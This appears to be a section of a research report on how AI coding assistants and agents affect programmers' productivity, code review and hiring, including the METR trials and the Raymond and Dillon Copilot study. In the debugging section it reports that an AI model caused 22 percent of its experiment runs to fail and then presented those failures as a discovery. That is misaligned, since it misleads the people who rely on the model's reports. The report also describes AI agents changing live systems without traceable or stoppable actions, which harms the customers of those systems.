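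A count of IT jobs from the government's monthly survey of employers took much longer to recover. It peaked at 3.6 million in March 2001 and did not pass that level until December 2016, according to *Analyzing Establishment Survey Data using Tools on the BLS Website*. The household survey may show a faster recovery because it counts computing jobs in every industry, including banks and hospitals.

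Students were slow to react to changes in the demand for programmers, and the effects lasted for years. US colleges awarded about 60,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004, many of them to people who had chosen the subject during the boom. By 2009 the number had fallen to about 38,000, and it did not return to 60,000 until 2015. Students who avoided computing in the mid-2000s missed a good job market, because the number of developers rose by more than a third between 2003 and 2008. Those who graduated in 2002 fared worst, because they had chosen the subject when programmers were in high demand and graduated after demand had fallen.

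### Offshoring to India

Many Americans blamed India for the missing jobs. Indian companies had won a lot of business in the late 1990s repairing old programs that could not handle dates after 1999. Clients learned that they could send written specifications to Bangalore and get working code back for much less than it cost at home. In 2002 the research company Forrester forecast that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015, about 473,000 of them in computing. The economist Alan Blinder later ranked computer programming among the easiest US occupations to move abroad.

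US computing employment rose by almost a million between 2000 and 2015. This does not prove Forrester's forecast wrong, because the 473,000 was an estimate of jobs leaving the country, and other jobs could appear in the meantime. But anyone who read it as a forecast of how much the field would shrink was badly mistaken.

Computer programmers bore most of the loss. By 2015 there were 239,000 fewer of them than in 2000. The crash and offshoring happened in the same years, so the employment figures cannot separate their effects. Programming jobs did not return when the rest of computing recovered, as one would expect if part of the work had moved abroad permanently or if routine coding had been automated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast that programming jobs would fall by 8 percent by 2024, according to Dice's *Programming Jobs Face Potential Decline* (2015). The bureau gave offshoring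 as one reason, noting that programming "can be done from anywhere in the world".

Pay also diverged modestly. The median computer programmer earned about $60,000 in 2002 and $100,390 in 2025, a drop of about 7 percent after inflation, while developers' pay rose slightly faster than prices.

Programmers were vulnerable to offshoring because their work started from a finished design. An American company could send a design abroad more easily than it could move the discussions that produced it. A complete written design is also the easiest thing to give a coding agent, so the work that moved to India in the 2000s is probably among the most exposed to AI now.

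### India's software companies since the AI boom

India's IT industry, including call centres and other office services, employed about 430,000 people in 2001 and close to 6 million by early 2026, according to its trade association, Nasscom. Worldwide, offshoring probably increased the number of people who program for a living, since lower costs led clients to order more software.

The large Indian companies traditionally hired tens of thousands of graduates a year, trained them, and charged clients for the hours they worked. They now hire far fewer. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest, took on about 100,000 graduates in the year to March 2022 and about 42,000 in the year to March 2025. Infosys hired about 85,000 in the year to March 2022 and planned to hire about 20,000 in the year to March 2026. AI can explain only part of this drop, because most of it came before coding agents were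 widely used and the 2022 figures reflect a rush of orders during the pandemic.

In July 2025 Tata Consultancy Services said it would dismiss about 12,000 people, or 2 percent of its staff, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the cause. The company's workforce fell from about 613,000 in June to about 582,000 in December, a much larger drop than the announced cuts, probably in part because it did not replace some people who left. Infosys grew over the same months, to about 337,000 employees.

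Indian suppliers that bill by the hour are unusually sensitive to automation. If an AI agent halves the hours in a maintenance contract, the supplier loses half the revenue from it unless the client orders more work. American companies could also use AI to bring the work home, or to manage more of it abroad. So far, firms that adopted GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, have not shifted hiring to India.

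### How coding agents differ from earlier tools

Gorelik concludes from this history that programmers will survive again. In his account, every earlier tool automated a chore, such as writing machine instructions or building the same form repeatedly, while people still decided exactly what a program should do and answered for that decision. He expects the work to move up towards design, as it did when developer jobs grew faster than programmer jobs.

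TPRI (2026), a report from a research group at Boston University, similarly concludes that mass unemployment among developers is unlikely soon, because the group expects people to keep designing new products and checking that the software matches the design.

The weak point in Gorelik's argument is that people had to be exact when they used earlier tools. Backus gives the example of finding the largest of a thousand results. A FORTRAN programmer no longer had to manage the computer's memory, but still had to choose a starting value and tell the computer to go through the results one by one, keeping the larger number each time. The compiler could not supply a step that the programmer forgot.

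A coding agent can answer a question whose terms the user has not fully defined. If an insurance manager asks which repair shops charge the most for similar damage, the agent has to decide what counts as similar. It might compare repairs to the same part or to the same model of car. With a 1980s report builder, a person had to define "similar" before getting any answer. The agent may choose a definition without mentioning it, and the manager may never notice. Somebody ought to check that choice, but this is a much smaller job than writing the program, and the manager may know more about car repairs than a developer does.

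Agents can also run their own code and fix what fails, whereas a CASE tool that generated a program from a faulty design could not detect the fault. Running the code reveals a crash, but not that the agent has compared the wrong repairs.

Gorelik writes that AI helps him most by making him state his assumptions before it builds anything. He takes this as proof that specifying the program is still human work. But working out what a customer really wants is a large part of a developer's job, and an agent that asks good questions might let the customer answer them directly, without a developer.

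The long record of failed forecasts should reassure programmers only a little, because bank tellers had a similar one just before mobile banking.

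## Which programming tasks AI tools take over

Coding agents can now write code and tests and fix many bugs with little help. They are much worse at working out what a program should do and at noticing when a plausible result is wrong. The evidence comes from ratings of what AI could do, records of what people use it for, and trials that compare developers working with and without it.

### Ratings of what AI could do

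Many exposure scores build on *GPTs are GPTs*, a study by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. The US government lists the tasks in each occupation. For every task, the researchers asked whether a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker needs without lowering quality. In their middle measure, a task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

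One listed task for computer programmers is writing, updating and maintaining programs for jobs such as tracking inventory. Under the scoring guide, a model can write and edit code following instructions on its own, so this task scores 1. If a programmer had five equally important tasks with scores of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the job's exposure would be 0.7.

The inventory task scores 1 whether AI saves half the time or nearly all of it, and the score doesn't reflect whether a warehouse would trust the result. The task also combines writing a program with maintaining one, although AI currently helps much more with new programs than with existing ones. The original ratings predate coding agents.

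### Records of actual use

Since early 2025 the Anthropic Economic Index has tracked what people do with Claude. Anthropic samples conversations, has Claude match each one to a task on the government's lists, and classifies the use as automating or complementary.

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory combined these records with Eloundou's ratings. A task counts towards an occupation's score only if it is rated as one that AI could speed up and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Uses in which AI does the task get full weight, and uses in which it assists a person get half. Computer programmers had the highest score of any occupation, at about 75 percent, and software testers scored about 52 percent. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group scored 33 percent, although AI could speed up 94 percent of their tasks according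 to the ratings.

The 75 percent score does not mean that Claude does three-quarters of a programmer's work. People may give it only the easy cases of a task, and the score does not measure how many hours the task takes or whether anyone kept the code. The records also omit developers who use other companies' tools.

### Early trials of coding assistants

In 2023, Peng and colleagues reported a trial in which 95 freelance programmers had to write a simple web server. Those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for the others. This result is the source of the claim that AI makes programmers 56 percent faster.

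Cui and colleagues ran trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in which randomly chosen developers got access to Copilot. Among the 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26 percent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a study of what AI lets developers do, reports another company trial in which developers with AI spent about 21 percent less time on a task.

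The 26 percent figure better reflects ordinary work, since few developers mostly write small programs from scratch, but it was measured with assistants that completed a few lines at a time. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. Seven took place in laboratories and only three in companies. Nine measured task time, four counted commits (saved sets of changes), and one counted lines of code. None of these measures shows how useful the finished software was.

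### METR's trials

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial on harder tasks. Sixteen experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude models of the time. According to *IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for AI-assisted programming, the developers were 19 percent slower with AI, although they had expected to be 24 percent faster and afterwards believed they had been 20 percent faster.

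Sixteen people is a small sample. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method suited to small groups and gets a range that just includes no slowdown. It also shows that "19 percent slower" and "24 percent more hours" both fit the data. The 19 percent is a typical change per task, so a one-hour task counts as much as a ten-hour one, while the 24 percent is the change in total hours, which gives long tasks more weight.

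In May 2025, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, asked 57 people at a technology company about coding assistants, and 44 reported productivity gains of at least 25 percent. METR's developers were just as confident that spring and were mistaken, so the gains reported in any survey on the subject may be wrong too.

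METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks.

| METR trial | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later ranges include zero, and METR considers the results very weak evidence of how large the speedup is. The trial required people to do half their tasks without AI, and many were no longer willing to. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not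 say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people.

These problems mostly keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of the data, so the true speedup was probably larger than the table shows. A later reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates an overall speedup of 6 percent, with estimates from 5 to 25 percent depending on the circumstances. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is weaker evidence of a speedup, because they also thought AI was helping when it slowed them down.

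METR has since turned to other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 that asked separately about speed and the value of the work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People use AI for tasks that would not have been worth doing by hand, such as building a dashboard for a researcher's data. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains. METR could inspect the work of two people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain, and judged that both had exaggerated.

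METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks they gave it, and METR treats them as an upper limit on productivity gains. Since early 2025, the evidence has shifted from a measured slowdown to a probable speedup, but the best trial of agents could not measure its size.

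### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed measurements from 2026 come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers at a mid-sized business software firm and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged into the shared code within a year. The firm paid for AI tools without limits.

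Developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then AI was writing about 90 percent of them, according to the company's labels. The researchers compared developers in the same way that the Craigslist study compared newspapers. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and, as use accumulated, reached 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

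AI's full effect could be to multiply pull requests by anywhere from 1.46 to 2.09, because the comparison misses anything that reached all developers at once, such as AI code review tools. Two methods that are more cautious put the average gain at 14 and 18 percent, though they tend to understate a gain that grows with use. If pull requests measured finished software, putting 1.46 into the jobs formula would give about 21 percent more jobs with an elasticity of 1.5, or 17 percent fewer with an elasticity of 0.5.

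The developers don't seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, which is less than 8 percent of a typical US developer's pay.

Managers gained the most, 86 percent, perhaps because AI let people who had largely stopped programming start again. Gains at the other grades ranged from 27 to 42 percent, and the differences among those grades could be due to chance. These results do not reproduce the earlier finding that less experienced developers gain more. He and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced developers made most of the gains.

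This firm was close to an ideal setting for AI, so other companies will probably gain less from it. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who produced about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. They also cite a study that found no significant change at a public-sector organisation.

### From new code to operations

The table rates how well AI did each programming task in 2026 and how good the evidence is.

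| Task | How AI does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New code | Alone if the change is small and clearly described, otherwise with supervision | Strong |
| Tests | Largely alone, once a person has decided what counts as correct | Moderate |
| Debugging | Largely alone if the fault causes an error, badly if the result looks plausible | Moderate |
| Migration | With supervision | Limited |
| Code review | Alone on many routine changes, otherwise alongside people | Strong on use, weak on quality |
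| Requirements | Badly | Indirect |
| System design | Badly without an expert | Indirect |
| Operations | With supervision, which is often poor | Limited |

**New code.** Pull requests that added features grew 2.1-fold per developer at the firm He and colleagues studied. Even cheap models now write working code. The Ruby on Rails team (2026) tests AI models on its popular toolkit for building websites, and a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai scored 83 percent at about five cents per attempt. Better models still don't always make good use of the toolkit. In 63 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overlooked the toolkit's own functions, or wrote substitutes for them, 28 times. Such code may work, but it leaves developers with more to maintain.

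AI helps much less with old code. After developers at He's firm adopted AI, their output rose by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022. In older codebases, including a core that the company began writing in 2012, it rose by 12 percent, which could be chance. The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 also came from mature projects, whose developers already knew the code well. An insurer with a twenty-year-old claims system should therefore expect smaller gains than a startup.

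**Tests.** Agents write tests as readily as other code, and they can run them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, claims that its GPT-6 Astra model, released in 2026, can also check that all the features of a website work, install software and troubleshoot problems on screen. But an agent that has misunderstood the request may write a test that contains the same mistake. Researchers have paid little attention to quality assurance. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 surveys of people who use coding assistants, and only four covered it, though many asked about generating tests.

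**Debugging.** Bug-fix pull requests grew more than any other kind at He's firm, by 2.6 times. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced. In a rough check, they found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

Agents do worse when a fault produces no error message. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models some of its own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). GPT-6 Astra, asked to run a small experiment on other AI models, limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 percent of the runs gave no answer. It then reported the failures as a discovery about the models, whereas a good programmer would have suspected the set-up first.

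**Migration.** AI is well suited to moving programs to a newer language or system, because the old program defines exactly what the new one must do and developers can check one against the other. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025) describes 39 migrations in which AI generated about 70 percent of the edits. The developers estimated that it halved the time, though this self-report should be treated with caution. The weak gains in old code at He's firm suggest that migrations are harder where nobody fully understands the old program.

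**Requirements and system design.** Very few studies have directly measured how well AI models do these tasks. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. The models could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. Turning a vague request into a precise software plan involves the same difficulty.

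Design mistakes can also stay hidden from the person who asked for the program. *IACDM* discusses security problems in apps built with Lovable, a tool that creates apps from plain descriptions. Lovable left users to set the rules for who could read which records, and most did not know how. The insurance company's developers would have to ask who may see medical details before building anything.

Operations work means releasing new versions of software, watching live systems and repairing them. Many companies already let AI agents make changes to these systems. Wagner (2026), in *AI agents are joyriding through production environments*, reports a survey in which the security company Palo Alto Networks found that businesses allow this without being able to trace the agents' actions or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such problems, so it benefits from alarming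 results. Still, a bad change to a live claims system harms customers at once, while a bad draft of new code does no harm until someone merges it.

### How Claude can write 90 percent of the code and still fail Epoch's tests

Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 filing that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on tasks drawn from their work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, but Epoch would still have sent Fable's work back.

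The two results measure different stages of the work. An engineer at Anthropic may reject two of Claude's drafts, then correct and merge the third, and the code still counts as Claude's. Epoch grades what a model produces without human correction. A draft that is 82 percent right can save an engineer hours, but a company that wants to replace the engineer needs a draft it can use unchanged.

Epoch's tasks also include graphic design and research planning, which have no tests that a model can run to find its mistakes. In the October round, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's charts.

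The 90 percent figure also covers only code. If writing code takes 30 percent of an engineer's time, AI that writes 90 percent of it makes the engineer about 1.37 times as productive, not counting time spent checking the result. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company did not become anywhere near 45 times as productive.

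An outside estimate supports this. METR examined Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, with AI assistance accounting for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), was published. A doubling would still be large, but it concerns progress in AI models, which depends on much besides programming.

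Epoch's experience also suggests how AI takes over a task. Its test originally included making basic charts, but Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch removed the task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. As long as a model's work needs correcting, someone has to read all of it. Once the work is reliably good enough, the task takes almost none of that person's time. Further small gains in quality could therefore suddenly reduce the labour a programming task needs.

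### Reviewing and checking as the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton found that code review held back firms that had adopted AI agents. At one firm studied by He et al., the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
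| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The firm kept up mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing. Late in the study, it also began letting AI approve some changes on its own. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

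Careful review would have used up much of the time that AI saved. The Microsoft developers in Kumar's survey spent 5 percent of their time on code review and 11 percent on coding. If each reviewer handled twice as many pull requests with the same care, review would take another 5 hours out of every 100 worked, nearly half of the 11 hours AI could save by doing all the coding.

AI-written pull requests also took about 20 percent longer between first human review and merging than others by the same author in the same month, even after the researchers adjusted for size. They drew 9 percent more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision, whereas at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, more of the code came back for changes. The delay at He's firm may therefore come from reviewers needing longer to understand code that nobody on the team had written.

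It is unclear whether thinner review has made software worse. At He's firm, developers did not have to undo a larger share of merged changes, and quality did not drop suddenly. But the share of changes undone does not capture failures in live systems or code that works but is hard to change later. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, found less encouraging results in a much larger sample of 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-generated software, reports that by May 2026 individual developers in this sample were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. Some increase in bugs per developer is expected when each developer ships more code. The rise in incidents per pull request is more worrying, because it suggests that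 the average change has become riskier.

Reviewing is hard to hand to newcomers because the people who can reliably check AI's work are mostly experienced developers. Newcomers also learn partly from reviews. If their pull requests are treated like everyone else's, a new developer at He's firm now receives written advice from a colleague on about one change in five, down from two in five.

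## Hiring at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot

Most trials and company records measure how much developers produce with AI, not how many developers firms then hire. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) examines hiring at 5,414 large companies between January 2021 and June 2025. Firms that bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot sooner because of when a routine contract meeting fell went on to hire fewer technical workers, with the drop mainly among junior programmers. They did not lose more of their existing staff. The study gives better causal evidence than other comparisons of firms, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

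The companies employ 45 million people worldwide, including about 1.65 million technical workers in the United States. That is 38 percent of the US programming workforce, broadly defined to include systems analysts and IT managers as well as developers. The average firm is 47 years old and has 823 technical workers. Raymond and Dillon took the dates of Copilot purchases from GitHub's licence records and the employment figures from Revelio Labs, which compiles job histories from public LinkedIn profiles.

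### Why a simple comparison misleads

Firms that bought Copilot were already hiring and growing faster than other firms before it went on sale, which complicates comparisons between the two groups. Each month, the buyers had hired new staff equal to 2.8 percent of their workforce, compared with 2.15 percent at the other firms. Their headcount had grown by 10.5 percent in the year to September 2022, compared with 5.4 percent at the other firms.

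Copilot for companies went on sale in January 2023, during a slump in technical hiring. Hiring had boomed in 2021 and began falling in March 2022, as interest rates rose. Firms that later bought Copilot had a larger increase in hiring during the boom than other firms, and a steeper fall afterward.

Raymond and Dillon show what happens when researchers ignore this. They ran two simple comparisons on their own data.

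| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm bought Copilot | −5% | +2% |
| Buyers and other firms, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 | −10% | +7% |

Hiring at firms that bought GitHub Copilot was slowing from an unusually high level, so AI seemed to have reduced it. AI also seemed to have increased headcount, because these firms still employed the people they had hired during the boom. A researcher could therefore use the same firms to argue that AI destroys programming jobs or that it creates them.

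### Contract reviews scheduled before Copilot existed

All 5,414 firms were already customers of GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI product that large companies use to store code, review changes and control who can alter it. About once a year, a customer's purchasing staff meet GitHub's sales representatives to adjust the number of licences and the terms.

At a large company, legal, security and purchasing staff usually have to approve a new tool before developers can install it. A manager who wants a tool between scheduled reviews has to make a special case and wait for each department, while a review already brings these people together. Even before Copilot, the share of firms adding ordinary GitHub licences rose from about 10 percent to 40 percent in the two months around a review.

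Raymond and Dillon used the date of each firm's first review after the Copilot launch, as GitHub had recorded it in December 2022. If one insurer had a review due in February 2023 and a similar insurer had one due in November, the first would probably consider Copilot nine months sooner, for a reason unrelated to how many programmers it wanted. Comparing their hiring during those months is close to an experiment that randomly assigns which firm gets the offer first.

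Firms adopted Copilot sooner after a review. Six months after their review, they were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have it than firms still waiting for theirs, and after a year they were about 20 points more likely. Firms do not seem to have bought Copilot early in anticipation of a review. Among firms without it, about 4 percent bought it in each month before the review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review.

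Firms with early reviews and firms with late reviews had similar hiring rates, growth and shares of junior staff. They differed in size because GitHub's sales teams had signed up the biggest customers early in the year and the reviews stayed on that schedule. Adjusting for separate hiring trends by firm size and industry barely changed the results.

### From 7.6 percent to 29 percent

A year after a review, firms were hiring 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month than firms that had not yet had one. The gap began about five months after the review.

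This is an average over all the reviewed firms, and for most of them the review did not change whether they had Copilot. Some would have bought it by then anyway, and others still had not. If a review affects hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole difference must come from the roughly one firm in five that bought it because of the review. The effect on those firms is therefore the effect of the review on hiring, divided by its effect on adoption. Raymond and Dillon did the main calculation with quarterly figures and logarithms:

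−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34

A change of −0.34 in the logarithm of hiring is a 29 percent fall, since e^−0.34 is about 0.71. The average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter before Copilot, so a firm that adopted because of its review would have hired about 39. Averaged over all reviewed firms, hiring fell only to about 51.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies the error, so the plausible range for the 29 percent estimate runs from a 61 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. The 7.6 percent estimate is more certain, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 14 percent. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Copilot reduced hiring, but poor evidence of how much. Using monthly figures changes the estimated fall from 29 to 34 percent, and an earlier version that Raymond and Dillon presented in July 2026 put it at 36 percent.

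Separations were 2.9 percent higher a year after a review, which could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12 percent. Firms also advertised about 14 percent fewer technical positions. Their advertisements stayed open no longer than before, so the firms seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them.

Technical headcount did not change detectably, but the fall implied by the hiring cut would be too small to detect with these data. The average firm hired 17.7 technical workers a month, so a 7.6 percent cut means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2 percent of its technical staff. The estimated change in headcount was a 1.6 percent fall. Dividing it by the effect on adoption, as was done for hiring, gives a technical workforce about 8 percent smaller after a year at firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. This figure is even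 less certain than the 29 percent.

The most obvious objection is that contract reviews might coincide with a company's annual budget, when managers reset their hiring targets. Raymond and Dillon tested this by moving every review date back a year, to a time before companies could buy Copilot, and found no clear effect on hiring. But they could follow firms for only two quarters after these false dates, and the effect after the real dates appeared mainly in the third and fourth quarters. Technical hiring was 3 percent lower two quarters after the false dates and 5 percent lower two quarters after the real ones, and either difference could be due to chance. The test therefore does not completely rule out a budget effect.

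Two other results are more convincing. Hiring of accountants did not fall after a review, though a general hiring freeze would have reduced it. Hiring of junior software engineers, where the real effect was concentrated, did not fall after the false dates.

### Which jobs firms stopped filling

Raymond and Dillon divided technical workers into eight roles and estimated how much of each role was coding. They had Claude read workers' LinkedIn descriptions of jobs they started between 2018 and 2022. Coding made up 47 percent of the described duties for software engineers, 36 percent for application developers, 33 percent for data engineers and 22 percent for quality assurance engineers. The share was lower in infrastructure (19 percent), cybersecurity (15 percent), systems (7 percent) and design engineering (5 percent).

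The junior category covered interns, trainees and early-career staff. It is broader than new graduates, since the junior software engineers had finished their bachelor's degrees 4.8 years earlier on average, compared with 8.7 years for the experienced ones.

Firms reduced hiring for jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding, and neither trait alone was enough to predict a decline. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in the four roles with the most coding and positive in the other four. The table shows the estimated effects on firms that adopted Copilot because of a review.

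| Workers | Change in quarterly hiring | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Only the result for junior engineers is reasonably clear. Raymond and Dillon describe hiring of experienced engineers as stable, but the range is wide enough to include a large fall or a large rise.

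Before firms adopted Copilot, 72 percent of their junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. The estimates imply that adoption reduced this share to 52 percent. If hiring in the other four roles did rise, some people who would have started as programmers may have found jobs in infrastructure or cybersecurity at the same companies. The study does not follow individual applicants, so it cannot confirm this.

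Experienced software engineers faced higher requirements. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, those newly hired were 1.3 more years past their degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Firms also hired about 13 percent fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number of positions they filled internally did not clearly change. These are averages over all reviewed firms, so the changes were probably larger at firms that adopted Copilot because of the review. Experienced programmers who already have a job may notice little, but those who have to look for a new employer face fewer openings and stronger competition.

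The finding that Copilot did not lead firms to shift hiring to India is tentative. Coding assistants might have made offshore teams more attractive by helping them understand unfamiliar code and communicate with headquarters, or they might have replaced offshore programmers first. A year after a review, technical hiring was about 6 percent lower in India and 3 percent lower in firms' home countries, but the Indian figure is so imprecise that the true change could be a fall or a rise of more than a third.

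### Why firms hired fewer novices

In early trials, less experienced developers gained the most from coding assistants. It may seem odd that firms then hired fewer of them, but a worker's gain in speed does not mean an employer needs more such workers. Raymond and Dillon do the arithmetic separately for each group of workers:

workers needed in a group = the group's share of tasks × total tasks / tasks per worker

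Suppose a firm has 1,000 programming tasks a month, split equally between junior and experienced staff, and each person completes 10. It needs 50 people in each group. Now suppose Copilot raises output per person by 25 percent for juniors and 10 percent for experienced staff, and the firm takes on 10 percent more work because software has become cheaper to make. Each group now has 550 tasks. The firm still needs 50 experienced people but only 44 juniors, because Copilot raised juniors' output more.

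Firms may also divide the work differently. If experienced staff use Copilot to do a tenth of the juniors' tasks, the firm needs only about 40 juniors, and 55 experienced people.

Copilot could also let juniors take over some of the experienced engineers' work, but Raymond and Dillon think this is less common because of how firms combine tasks into each job. At the insurance company, a junior might write the screen where customers upload photographs, a separate task that a colleague can describe in advance and check afterwards. The experienced engineer also writes code, but has to decide how the app will exchange data with the old claims system and negotiate with the team that runs it. Copilot can help with the coding in both jobs, but coding is a larger and more separable part of the junior's.

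Managers may also have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. AI assistants do not seem to have saved enough work to justify a technical workforce 8 percent smaller. Chen and Stratton measured a 9 percent rise in commits after firms adopted assistants, and a 5 percent rise in pull requests that could have been due to chance. If programmers became 9 percent more productive in everything they did, a firm could do the same work with about 8 percent fewer people, but coding takes up only about 30 percent of their week. Either the estimated fall in headcount is too large or managers were acting partly on savings that had not yet happened. Raymond and Dillon cannot distinguish between the effects of expected and actual savings. If expectations caused much of the fall, junior hiring could recover at firms where the tools saved less work than managers expected.

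### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Quarterly technical hiring at the average firm fell 29 percent, from 55.3 people in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. These figures are coincidentally close to the estimated effect of Copilot on firms that adopted it because of a review, but they measure the slump from all causes.

Much of the slump in hiring was unrelated to Copilot. At firms that never bought it, monthly hiring also fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon calculated Copilot's share of the decline under three assumptions.

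| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm had the small average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot affected only the firms that adopted because of a review | 3 | 19% |
| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

On these assumptions, general conditions therefore account for at least half of the fall. Raymond and Dillon suggest several causes, including higher interest rates, companies correcting for overhiring during the pandemic, and changes in the tax treatment of software development. The remainder could also include effects of AI unrelated to buying Copilot.

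The true share could be higher than 51 percent, because firms that were eager to buy Copilot may have cut hiring by more than firms that bought it only after a meeting prompted them. The eager firms may also have cut hiring by less, if they used Copilot to expand. The 19 percent figure is probably too low, because it is based on the assumption that Copilot had no effect on the eager firms. If the 29 percent estimate is about right, the true share is probably between 19 and 51 percent.

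None of this measures the effect on programming jobs in the whole economy. Applicants these firms turned away may have found work at smaller companies. But if Copilot helped adopters take customers from their competitors, the competitors may have hired fewer programmers too.

The results also concern a coding assistant, not an agent. The business versions of Claude Code and Cursor arrived in August and October 2025, after the data ends. Agents could reduce junior hiring further or begin to reduce hiring of experienced engineers. The cuts could also reverse if firms find after several years that they have trained too few experienced engineers. One year of data after each review cannot show which will happen.

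### Studies that found more hiring

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) also studied Copilot, in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that firms that adopted it were 3 to 5 percent more likely to hire software engineers in a given month than similar firms that did not. Amor, in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, reports that the study covered about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024 and that the increase for entry-level staff was 6.6 percent.

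The two studies disagree partly because they measure hiring differently. Baird and colleagues measured whether a firm hired at least one software engineer in a month, so a company that cuts its hiring from ten engineers a month to six counts as hiring both before and after the cut. Raymond and Dillon also found no change in whether firms hired anyone, only in how many people they hired.

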